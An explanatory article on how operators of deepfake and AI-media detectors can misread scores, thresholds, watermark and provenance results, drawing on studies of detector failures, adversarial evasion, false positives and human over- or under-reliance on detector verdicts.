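# How human operators learn the limits of automated detection systems for manipulated media

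## What a detector tells its operator

Automated detection systems for manipulated media, or *detectors*, are programs that estimate whether artificial intelligence (AI) made or altered an image, video, sound recording or text. Newsrooms, social media platforms and investigators use them because AI can now produce lifelike faces, voices and scenes, including deepfakes, which show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A detector's *operator* is the person who uses its output to decide something about a piece of media. Detectors' mistakes follow patterns, so much of an operator's skill lies in knowing when to believe the result.

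The operator's decision depends on the job. A journalist chooses whether to publish a clip, hold it, or run it with a warning that it is unconfirmed. A fact-checker usually sees a clip after it has spread and has to tell the public what it is. Platform moderators label, remove, escalate or leave up large numbers of posts. A forensic analyst examines a file for the police, a court or an editor and gives an opinion on its origin that other people will act on.

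One case from Maryland involved several of these jobs at once. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) recounts that several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many went on to interview parents, which amplified the allegation. The principal received death threats. The police called on two forensics experts and on FBI consultants. A disgruntled employee had made the recording with voice-cloning software.

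A detector tells its operator only part of what they need to know. In May 2020, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI gathered about 40 journalists, fact-checkers, human rights workers and technologists for a workshop. *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, its account of the workshop, accepted detectors for choosing which items a human should review on large platforms, but rejected them as a basis for deciding about any single item. It rejected that use partly because detectors were not accurate enough, and partly because even a perfect detector would not establish whether an item misleads anyone, since an authentic photograph can carry a false caption and a manipulated one can be obvious satire.

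### Three kinds of tool

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers train them on authentic and synthetic media to separate the two by statistical traces, such as regularities in noise, colour or movement. A positive result means that the item resembles the synthetic examples more than the authentic ones. A negative result means that the program found too few of the traces it was trained to detect, which can happen for several reasons. In the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente of the human rights organisation WITNESS described tests of cheap and free detectors from February 2024. They used an image generator to replace a car with a tank in a real photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and the detector rated the result as probably not AI-generated. The tools have changed since then, but a classifier can still miss a synthetic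 edit when most of the picture is a real photograph. Edits made with ordinary software may also escape a classifier trained only on the traces of AI.

Other tools read watermarks, which are imperceptible patterns that a generator embeds in the pixels, sound or wording of its output for a matching reader to detect. The best-known is Google's SynthID. When Google announced a reader for it, AIhub (2025) pointed out that the tool recognises only the watermark, not AI content in general. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the reader in its Gemini app, a positive result means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. A genuine photograph with one corner retouched by Google's AI may therefore also test positive.

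A missing watermark does not show that an image is authentic. The image may come from another company's generator or from software that embeds no mark. Google acknowledges that repeated alterations can destroy its mark and that very small edits may never carry one, so it overstates the case when it tells users on the same page that a missing mark means its AI was not involved. Even when two companies use the same watermark, one company's checker may not recognise the other's files. EBU, the association of public broadcasters, notes in its guide for journalists that OpenAI now embeds SynthID in its own output, yet Gemini recognises only files from Google's tools. OpenAI also warns developers that a negative result from its checker does not rule out another company's model. An operator who tests a ChatGPT image in Gemini can therefore get a negative result even though the image is wholly synthetic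 and carries a watermark.

A signed provenance record is a declaration of a file's history that travels with the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program records when and with what tool it made the file, and whether AI was involved. It adds a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a private key. The operator's software then recomputes the hash and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

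A valid record means that the declaration is intact and that a trusted signer made it, but not that the picture is true. The software performs no AI check, as the news-media standards body IPTC (2026) stresses in its answers to publishers' questions, so the operator has to read what the record declares. A valid record may name a camera or an image generator. An invalid record may point to tampering, but Google's help page also lists unsupported versions and software bugs among the causes. A missing record means very little at present, because anyone can remove one and many platforms routinely do. IPTC notes that LinkedIn displays an icon for the credentials but strips the record from the image it shows. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe", and IPTC hopes that a missing record will one day count against a file.

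An accurate provenance record can still be used to mislead. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from a Microsoft study in which an attacker makes a small edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, then attaches credentials that correctly disclose the use of AI. The disclosure casts doubt on the whole picture. Microsoft's researchers modelled 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints (codes computed from the content and looked up in a registry). The Decoder reports that only 20 gave what the researchers call high-confidence authentication, and these required either a validated record or a watermark that leads to one. Microsoft would show the public only high-confidence results and reserve the rest for forensic specialists.

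### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's raw output is a *score*, usually a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. The *threshold* is the cut-off above which the detector reports "AI". Some products display the score, and others show only the resulting yes or no. A *false positive* is authentic media that the detector reports as AI-made or manipulated, and a *false negative* is AI-made or manipulated media that it reports as authentic. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic items. The vendor of a commercial product often sets the threshold.

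*Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes one way to choose the threshold above which a detector flags an image. The developer first decides what false-positive rate is tolerable, then runs the finished detector on a set of authentic images and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For *n* images and a tolerated rate *ρ*, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *ρ*), rounded up to a whole number. With 999 images and a rate of 5%, that is the 950th score. Forty-nine of the images score above it, and a new authentic image has at most a 5% chance of doing so. With fewer than 19 images, no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% rate, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the detector flags nothing.

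The guarantee holds only if future authentic images do not differ systematically from the ones used to set the threshold. If a developer used sharp press photographs, the guarantee does not cover stills from a security camera. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the media a detector was built on and the media it is now used on. The method also does not limit false negatives, because no fake images were used to set the threshold.

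### Why "85% AI" is rarely an 85% chance

Many operators will read "85% AI" as an 85% probability that the item is fake. That reading is correct only if the detector has good *calibration*, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) gives the example of an observer who reports 80% confidence and should then be correct 80% of the time. Developers mostly train classifiers to separate real items from fake ones, and a classifier can do that well even when its confidence scores are far too high or too low.

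A detector's confidence scores can also be almost useless to an operator judging whether a particular answer is right. Postiglione and colleagues tested 95 detectors on videos that volunteers had filmed at home and on deepfakes made from those videos. The detectors did little better than chance, and their average confidence was 0.815 when they were right and 0.798 when they were wrong.

Developers can correct a detector's scores after training by comparing past scores with the known truth, but the correction is specific to the material they used. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) fitted a correction to one detector on six generators that it handled well, then applied it unchanged to 21. He measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share of fakes. The error averaged 0.033 on generators where the detector separated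 real from fake well, but 0.451, or about 45 percentage points, where it could barely separate them. This is a preprint by a single author, and about 83% of his test images were fake, so the size of these errors may not carry over to a newsroom. The pattern is plausible, though, and it is a problem for operators because the score is least reliable on unfamiliar generators, where they most want help. Biswas could correct the error with labelled examples from the new generator, but an operator checking a new clip seldom has them.

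*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that even a seemingly trivial change, re-encoding the test files, roughly doubled an image detector's calibration error, to about 0.011. That error is still small, but according to the paper, a threshold tuned on one kind of file does not transfer unchanged to another.

What a score means also depends on the *base rate*, the share of fakes among the items an operator checks. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the items are fake, as in the sets that Postiglione and colleagues used. Among items that score 85%, there are 85 fakes for every 15 authentic ones. Now suppose an operator uses the detector on an inbox in which one item in 20 is fake, and it scores fakes and authentic items the same way as before. The inbox has 19 authentic items for each fake, where the test set had one, so for every 85 fakes that score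 85%, there are now 15 × 19 = 285 authentic items with that score. The probability that an item scoring 85% is fake is therefore 85 in 370, or 23%.

Operators can also misread a percentage as the share of the picture that is artificial. CJR gives the example of a photo that a tool rates "70 percent human" and "30 percent artificial". A reporter learns very little from this rating about which elements someone altered, and less about whether the picture is a fair record of the event.

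### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a moderation team receives 2,000 clips, of which 100 are fake and 1,900 are real, a base rate of 5%. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real clips. It therefore flags 90 fakes and 95 real clips, so 49% of its flags are correct. Of the 1,815 clips it clears, 10 are fake, or 0.6%.

An operator who had read only "catches 90%, with 5% false positives" might have expected far more of the flags to be correct. On a test set of 2,000 clips, the same size as the team's queue but with 1,000 fakes, the same detector would raise 950 flags, and 900 of them (95%) would be correct. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. In the team's queue, the detector judges 1,895 clips correctly, just under 95%, but a program that called every clip real would get 1,900 right.

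The detector is still useful here. Any clip has a 5% chance of being fake before the check; a flag raises that to about one in two, and a clearance lowers it to about one in 180. But suppose the people who make the fakes learn to evade the detector through *adversarial manipulation*, which means altering or choosing media to cause a wrong verdict. For instance, they might add noise or pick a generator whose fakes it often misses. The catch rate falls to 45%, and nothing else changes.

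| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Real clips flagged | 95 | 95 |
| All flags | 185 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 32% |
| Clips cleared | 1,815 | 1,860 |
| Fakes among cleared clips | 10 (0.6%) | 55 (3.0%) |

The clearance has lost most of its value, since a cleared clip now has a 3.0% chance of being fake, compared with 5% for an unchecked clip. The results still appear on the screen in the same format and look as precise as before, with each clip either flagged or not. A careful team might notice that flags have dropped from 185 to 140, but they couldn't tell from the count alone whether the detector was failing, because a detector that was working properly would also raise about 140 flags in a week when only 47 of the 2,000 clips were fake.

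To use this detector well, the team has to learn how often it errs and on what kinds of input. Measuring how often it errs requires *ground truth*, the established fact of whether each item is authentic, for a sample of both the flagged and the cleared clips. The team also has to find *failure regions*, describable kinds of input on which the detector is often wrong. Suppose that 200 of the real clips are phone recordings of another screen, that these account for 60 of the 95 false positives, and that none of the fakes are recordings of this kind. An operator who knows only the error rates will treat each of the 185 flags as about equally likely to be right or wrong. One who also knows about the phone recordings can disregard those 60 flags, and 90 of the remaining 125, or 72%, are right. Real failure regions have less clear boundaries and also contain some fakes.

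## Where detectors fail and why the failures move

A classifier learns whatever separates the fakes from the authentic items in its training material, and the difference may have nothing to do with fakery. Skyra, a video detector built on a language model that accepts images, is a clear example. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one version of Skyra on fakes from a single generator. It caught 34% of them when the clips varied in length, and 96% when every clip lasted about five seconds. The researchers suspected that Skyra was relying on the time labels it receives with each frame, so they replaced the labels with plain frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Across eight generators, Skyra's detection rate had been 49 percentage points higher for clips ending at exactly five seconds than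 for other clips. Without the time labels, the gap was 1.5 points. Skyra's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes it catches and the share of real clips it accepts, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

Operators would probably not have guessed that a clip's length mattered so much. Most of the failure regions researchers have described are easier to recognise, but they too arise from distribution shift.

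### Tests on media found in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. They came from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free detection site for journalists and fact-checkers that later opened to the public. Seven labellers traced the items to their sources, looked for signs of manipulation, and left out any whose authenticity they could not determine. The researchers scored detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

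Nine open-source detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the test data from their original publications, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the AUCs of the three video detectors in their main table fell by only about 41%.

Commercial detectors did better. The best had an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when no source settled whether a recording was fake, the labellers called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did. The best image detector was right about 99% of the images it flagged but missed 29% of the fakes, so an operator could have relied on its flags far more than on its clearances. However, most of the images in the collection were fake, and a smaller share of its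 flags would be correct in an ordinary inbox, where fakes are rarer.

Part of the gap between free and commercial tools came from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% on the same benchmark by adjusting the training settings of one of the simple open-source image detectors. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested tools on political deepfakes that had spread on social media since 2018. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all of them struggled, and simple manipulations could mislead them, especially in video.

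The newest test uses images that have mostly circulated as evidence for claims about public events. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 images that AI had made or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They confirmed AI's role in each of the 600 through a creator's disclosure, an original photograph or a published investigation. Ten of the detectors were conventional image classifiers, which on average caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight were general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about a picture, which on average caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

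At least three quarters of the 24 detectors classified each of 222 AI images (37%) as real. An operator who checks an image with a second detector will therefore often get the same mistake. Yu and colleagues paired detectors of different types and flagged an image if either detector did. When they added a conventional classifier to a general-purpose model, balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of 80 pairings, because the classifier added false alarms as well as correct detections.

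The 600 images are all documented cases, so they are not a random sample of what reaches a newsroom. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the images or on news about them. For 126 images, the researchers tested both the post as it had circulated and a crop of the picture alone. Cropping raised the conventional classifiers' catch rate by 5 points on average and lowered that of the general-purpose models by 13, because it removed captions and visible generator logos that the general-purpose models had used. An operator may therefore get a different answer from the same tool depending on whether they upload a screenshot or the image itself.

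### Generators the detector has not seen

Each family of generators leaves its own statistical traces, and a detector trained on the traces of older generators may miss those of a new one. Liang and colleagues tested this on videos of wars, disasters and other crises. They gave nine generators the first frame of a real clip and a description of it, and had each one generate a continuation. The seven conventional detectors they tested had published AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99. On the new videos, their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. The AUC was below 0.5 in 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, meaning the fakes tended to get lower "AI" scores than the real clips. The published figures came from other, less demanding collections, so the fall is not due to new generators alone.

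The ranking of the detectors also changed for the six of the seven that had results on the same public benchmark. The detector ranked second on the benchmark came last of the six on the crisis videos, and the one ranked last came third. The best detector also varied by generator, with two detectors each coming first on four generators and a third coming first on the remaining one. Published rankings are therefore a poor guide to choosing a tool unless the operator expects fakes similar to those used in the ranking.

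Unfamiliarity itself seems to cause failures. Chandra and colleagues found that two video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step. After the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the collection, including some of these clips, the deficit shrank to 5%.

Looking harder at the clip may not help either. In a study by Liang and colleagues, the fakes most likely to fool an operator were also hard for the software. They set aside 633 generated clips that all five of their human reviewers had judged real. On these and the matching real clips, Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the study, reached a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

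### Compression and re-posting

Platforms shrink and re-encode what people upload. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a review by Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), explains that this processing hides the obvious traces of generation, leaves subtler ones, and adds patterns of its own. A detector trained on clean files then has fewer traces to find, and some of the patterns it picks up come from the platform.

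BitMind, a company that sells detection, measured how image processing affects its own product. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) report an AUC of 0.936 on the original images of a public benchmark, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after the images were shrunk. But the AUC rose to 0.996 after the images went through a face-enhancement program, so processing does not always make fakes harder to detect.

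A clip that has spread widely may have gone through several rounds of this. Liang and colleagues simulated the re-sharing of videos on social media and tested five configurations of detectors built from multimodal language models. On average, the share of fakes they caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. If the simulation is roughly accurate, a detector's clearing a widely shared copy is almost no evidence that the clip is authentic, and operators would do better to test the earliest copy they can find.

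A file's contents also affect accuracy. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, retrained image detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text laid over them. Retrained audio detectors were 8% less accurate on clips with background noise, 18% less accurate on clips with music and 35% less accurate on silent stretches. A silent stretch contains no voice to assess, so an operator should find out whether a tool includes silences when it averages the score for a long recording.

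### Poor light, blur and retouching

The failures described so far are mostly fakes that a detector passes as genuine. Poor light, blur and retouching also produce the opposite error, because they can give a genuine photograph some of the features of a synthetic one. *Testing AI or Not* (2023), by the investigative group Bellingcat, reports an early example in which the detector AI or Not wrongly flagged six of 20 photographs from competitions. The photographs were generally very sharp, detailed and brightly coloured. Several had unusual lighting or a large depth of field, and one was a long exposure. Phones have since made the boundary between genuine and synthetic images harder to draw. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that night mode, portrait mode and similar functions already use AI to improve a picture as the phone takes it.

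NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested five detectors on photographs from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It chose 15 authentic images from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile hitting a ship or smoke rising from a nuclear facility. NewsGuard submitted all 45 images to the free or cheapest version of each detector and counted a score of 50% or more as an "AI" result. The table shows how many images each detector flagged, out of 15 in each column.

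| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because the report gives it both as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be eleven. Together, the five detectors wrongly flagged authentic photographs in 10 of 75 tests, or 13%. Two detectors wrongly flagged none, but 15 photographs are too few to show that they rarely make this error. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

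Three of the vendors gave NewsGuard explanations for the false positives. ScamAI's co-founder said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. The head of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive listed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, and said that photographs from conflict zones often have several of these. Nobody tested the explanations on these images, but they are plausible. If they are right, the tools are least reliable on much of the material that war reporters have to check.

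The results on lightly edited images reflect a disagreement about what a detector should flag. ScamAI's co-founder said his product counts any AI filter as manipulation. Sightengine's founder said his basic model should flag only images that are wholly generated or heavily edited. Most operators want to know whether a picture shows what happened, so they would usually still count a brightened photograph with a blurred background as genuine. By that standard, AI or Not wrongly flagged 14 of 30 genuine pictures and Hive wrongly flagged 4. But AI or Not caught every picture whose meaning had been changed by editing, while Hive missed at least four.

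In March 2026, Hive was involved in a much more public error. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café after rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users shared the clip with a screenshot in which Hive reportedly rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. Grok, X's chatbot, also called the clip a deepfake, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

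There is strong evidence that the video is authentic. The US fact-checking site PolitiFact found that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit and that the interior matched a video from September 2025. GetReal Security, another detection company, found no sign of AI in the sound or picture. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background and that this misled Hive. Hive did not answer when they asked, and in their own test it flagged only 4 of the 15 photographs with that kind of edit, so the cause of the 96.9% score remains unknown. Nobody could have told from the score alone that Hive was wrong in this case.

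### False alarms from a watermark reader

Blur or odd lighting should not affect a watermark reader in the same way, but the reader can still report a mark that is not there. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. It checks images, video and audio for the use of AI products from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a wider range than the Gemini reader covers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had used an earlier version for nearly a year, and had spent the previous few months monitoring images posted by politicians and election candidates. It ran some of those images through the public tool, which labelled five that looked genuine as "made or edited with Google AI".

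One of the five images showed a candidate for the Welsh parliament with supporters and posters, and another showed a Scottish councillor's group in a car park. A third came from the account of an MP's guide dog. The people who posted the images, or their staff, denied using AI, though the councillor said only that he had not knowingly edited his. The detector's version for journalists, which adds a confidence rating and a map of where it found the mark, gave little help. It reported "high confidence" for the car park picture and highlighted the trees in the background. In the picture of the dog, it located the mark in a patch of grass.

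Google replied that people who use the detector without prior suspicion are more likely to get a false positive. This is the base-rate effect again, since most photographs that politicians post are genuine. Google also described a trade-off in setting the threshold. The detector has to recognise marks that later alterations have weakened, but the fainter the signals it accepts, the more often it will mistake a chance resemblance for a mark.

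On 15 October, a few days after Full Fact first contacted Google, the company changed the tool, and the verdict on all five images became "Unsure", which Google said covers ambiguous or faint signals. The new verdict reflects the uncertainty better, but a genuine photograph with a chance resemblance and an AI image with a damaged mark could presumably both receive it. The update did not remove the problem. Full Fact later found that the tool flagged a September photograph of another MP at a care home, and she too said that no AI was involved.

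Full Fact calls its five cases "likely" false positives because a phone or an app may have used AI for a small correction without the owner's knowledge. It did not measure how often such errors occur, and it still considers the tool invaluable. The cases show that an operator can't treat a positive watermark result as conclusive when the mark covers a meaningless part of the picture and nothing else points to AI.

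### Small edits that change the meaning

WITNESS's test with the tank was an early example of a detector missing a small edit because most of the picture was real. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors on 20 edited images and their originals. In 17 of the pairs, most of the detectors accepted both versions as real. One pair involved a photograph of a shopfront from which someone had removed two parked vehicles before submitting it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the detectors accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

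Video detectors have the same weakness. Many are built on the assumption that a fake is fake throughout and that the manipulation is in the face. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some faces were synthetic, and 17% lower on videos in which someone had altered an object, a place or a body.

Results were more encouraging for NewsGuard's heavily edited images, of which ZeroGPT caught 14 of 15 and AI or Not caught all 15. But both also flagged most of the lightly edited images, so their flags did little to distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones. NewsGuard's editors had also passed each photograph through a commercial AI tool, which may leave traces well beyond the edited area. An operator who has the original photograph can compare the two versions directly, which is more useful for this kind of fake than any detector score.

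### Under-represented languages and people

Developers train detectors on the media they can collect, which is often in English. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, where nearly 79% of the material is English, the retrained audio detectors were on average 7% less accurate on other languages. That figure combines some 40 languages, so the gap for any one language could be much larger or smaller.

There is less evidence about how detectors' accuracy varies between groups of people. Chandra and colleagues compared accuracy on images by skin colour and found no statistically significant difference, but they suspect the detectors did too badly on all the images for a difference to appear. Their result therefore does not show that detectors are equally accurate for everyone. An operator who works mainly with recordings in a language with few speakers, or with faces that are rare in the usual training sets,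 has very little published evidence to go on.

### The adversary's two aims

All the failures above can happen by accident, but some people want a detector to fail. In *What I See is What I Hear*, a study of how deaf and hearing people judge deepfakes, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe two goals for such an adversary: to have a fake accepted as authentic, and to have authentic media rejected as fake.

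Changes made to evade a detector lower its accuracy. The loss from ordinary processing is a rough minimum for the loss an adversary can cause, because the adversary can apply the same processing. In BitMind's test of its own product, the worst ordinary processing cut the AUC from 0.936 to 0.799. Miyachi and Uys also cite earlier work in which simple changes pushed several open-source detectors below chance. For the operator, a result that finds no manipulation is therefore least reliable in the cases that matter most, where someone had a reason to deceive and could test the fake on a detector beforehand.

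Discrediting authentic media takes less skill, because the adversary doesn't have to alter the file. They only have to find one detector that wrongly flags it, and they can try as many as they like. In NewsGuard's test, the five detectors between them wrongly flagged 6 to 10 of the 15 authentic photographs, depending on how far their errors overlapped. Someone willing to try all five could therefore have found a false "AI" result for 40% to 67% of the photographs, even though the error rate for a single detector averaged only 13%.

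Some AI detectors may be fake. The news agency AFP investigated JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely, three services that claim to measure how much of a text AI has written, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn in 2026. AFP's fact-checkers submitted human-written texts in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, including passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916. Every sample received a high AI score, and so did nonsense text. JustDone rated a human-written report on the war with Iran as 88% AI, then offered to "humanise" it for up to $9.99. Two of the services seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggests that their results may be scripted. Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic who studies detection tools, called the services scams. TextGuard said its results were accurate within its own technology. JustDone said that no detector is completely accurate and that its free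 version may be less precise.

In Hungary, pro-government influencers claimed that AI had written an entire document outlining the opposition's election campaign, and they circulated screenshots of JustDone's results as proof. Researchers use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit people gain by dismissing authentic material as AI. A screenshot of a percentage is useful for this purpose because most people who see it can't tell a serious detector from a fraudulent one. Sometimes people dismiss material without using a detector. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told BOOM that the realism of AI now provides an "instant alibi" for doubting any footage of abuses, with no evidence beyond the claim that nobody can know what is real.

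When somebody sends an operator a clip with a detector's result, the operator needs to check the result as well as the clip. The sender may have tried several tools and kept only the result that supported their view.

### Why a list of known failures goes out of date

A list of the failure regions above would help an operator, but it would be incomplete from the start. Chandra and colleagues found that many errors had no visible feature in common. About a third of the audio errors involved background music, and only 5% of the image errors involved text overlays. In many of the other cases, an operator looking at the item would have had no warning that the detector might fail.

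The card would also become outdated, partly because generators change. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, explains in CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors become outdated when their training material lacks new types of data. Miyachi and Uys compared successive versions of BitMind's detectors on media from generators that were new to the oldest version. Between the oldest and newest versions, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. BitMind sells a continually updated detector, so it benefits commercially from this result, but the result is consistent with what Chandra and colleagues found when they retrained detectors on diffusion videos.

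Authentic media change too. As phones and editing apps apply more AI to ordinary photographs, a detector that once separated camera pictures from synthetic ones will be used on more pictures that are partly captured by a camera and partly synthetic.

Adversaries can read the same research as operators, so once a weakness is public, fakes that exploit it may become more common just as operators learn to look for them. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection because they fear people could use it to develop fakes that evade detection.

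Detectors also change, and an update that improves results on one type of video can leave a larger gap on another. When Chandra and colleagues retrained video detectors on recent material, the deficit on videos that mix real and synthetic faces shrank from 31% to 17%, but the deficit on manipulations outside the face grew from 17% to 35%. These figures compare each group with all other videos, so part of the increase may come from better results elsewhere. Even so, an operator who had learned to worry mainly about mixed faces would now need to worry more about manipulations outside the face.

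Vendors can change a commercial product without the operator noticing. AI or Not wrongly flagged six of Bellingcat's 20 photographs in 2023 and one of NewsGuard's 15 in 2026. The product may have improved, or Bellingcat's competition photographs may have been harder, and we can't tell which from these two results. SynthID certainly changed, because it gave a different verdict on the same five images within days. Such an update can make some of what operators have learned from experience out of date, and they can only find out how the new version behaves on their own material by testing it again.

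## How a detector's verdict changes a person's judgement

Operators who see a detector's verdict have usually also watched or heard the item, and they may know where it came from. They have to decide how much the verdict should change their minds, and they can give it too much weight or too little.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict over other evidence. A fact-checker might have a witness, an original file and a matching location for a clip, and still call it fake because a detector scored it at 96%. The opposite mistake is to ignore a tool that would have helped. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes one form of this, *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using software after seeing even minor mistakes and penalise it more harshly than they would a human adviser.

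In one experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so they undervalued the best tool most. An operator could make the same mistake with a detector that is usually right, although drawing diagrams is very different from checking media.

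In a laboratory experiment on AI-written fake news, participants relied more on ChatGPT than on other people (Fu and Hanaki, 2026, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*). Participants performed better when they relied on good advice, whatever its source.

The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the detector when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. General scepticism does not achieve this, because an operator who doubts every verdict more will also reject more of the correct ones.

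### Acting on a flag and relaxing after a clearance

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish *compliance*, acting on an alarm, from *reliance* in a narrower sense, taking no action when there is no alarm. An operator complies by treating a flagged clip as suspect and relies by treating a cleared clip as safe. The same operator may trust the detector too little when it flags a clip and too much when it clears one.

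Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, summarise Chancey and colleagues' 2017 study of automated alarms. In that study, the rate of false alarms affected whether people acted on alarms but not whether they relaxed when there was no alarm. The reverse was true of the rate of misses.

Operators also discover false positives more readily than false negatives. In the earlier worked example, 95 of the moderation team's 185 flags were false positives. The team would discover most of these because moderators examine flagged clips. It would find any of the 10 fakes among the 1,815 cleared clips only if it sampled its clearances or somebody outside exposed one. After a few weeks, the moderators would have seen many false alarms and hardly any misses. They might start to dismiss flags, although about half were correct, and they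 would have little reason to doubt clearances, even after evasion had made these much less reliable. False positives therefore reduce trust gradually, while false negatives may not affect it until one becomes a public embarrassment.

Zhou and colleagues tested how people treat flags and clearances when they are told a detector's false-positive rate. They asked 390 American adults to judge portraits of real and synthetic faces, 32 with each of two fictitious detectors. They told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. The advice from each was actually arranged to be right for exactly half of the images, so any difference in how participants treated the two came from the description alone. Before the task, the researchers had half of the participants read about deepfake kidnapping scams and cyberbullying to make the risk seem greater. The table shows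 how often participants followed each kind of advice.

| Group and advice | Detector described as 3% false positives | Detector described as 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No reading, "synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
| No reading, "real" | 67% | 74% |
| Read about harms, "synthetic" | 57% | 63% |
| Read about harms, "real" | 70% | 72% |

Participants who had read nothing were less willing to believe a flag from the detector with more false alarms. But they were more willing to believe its clearances, which one would not expect from Chancey's results. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a detector that flags so readily would miss few fakes. That inference would be sound if the detectors differed only in their thresholds. However, participants knew nothing about either detector's false negatives, and a poor detector can have high rates of both errors, so knowing only the false-positive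 rate gives an operator no basis for trusting a clearance.

Participants who had read about the harms of deepfakes were more likely to follow flags from the detector with more false alarms. Perhaps people who are worried about deepfakes prefer a detector that flags too much. The evidence for this is weak, because the reading did not raise participants' ratings of the risk at the end of the study.

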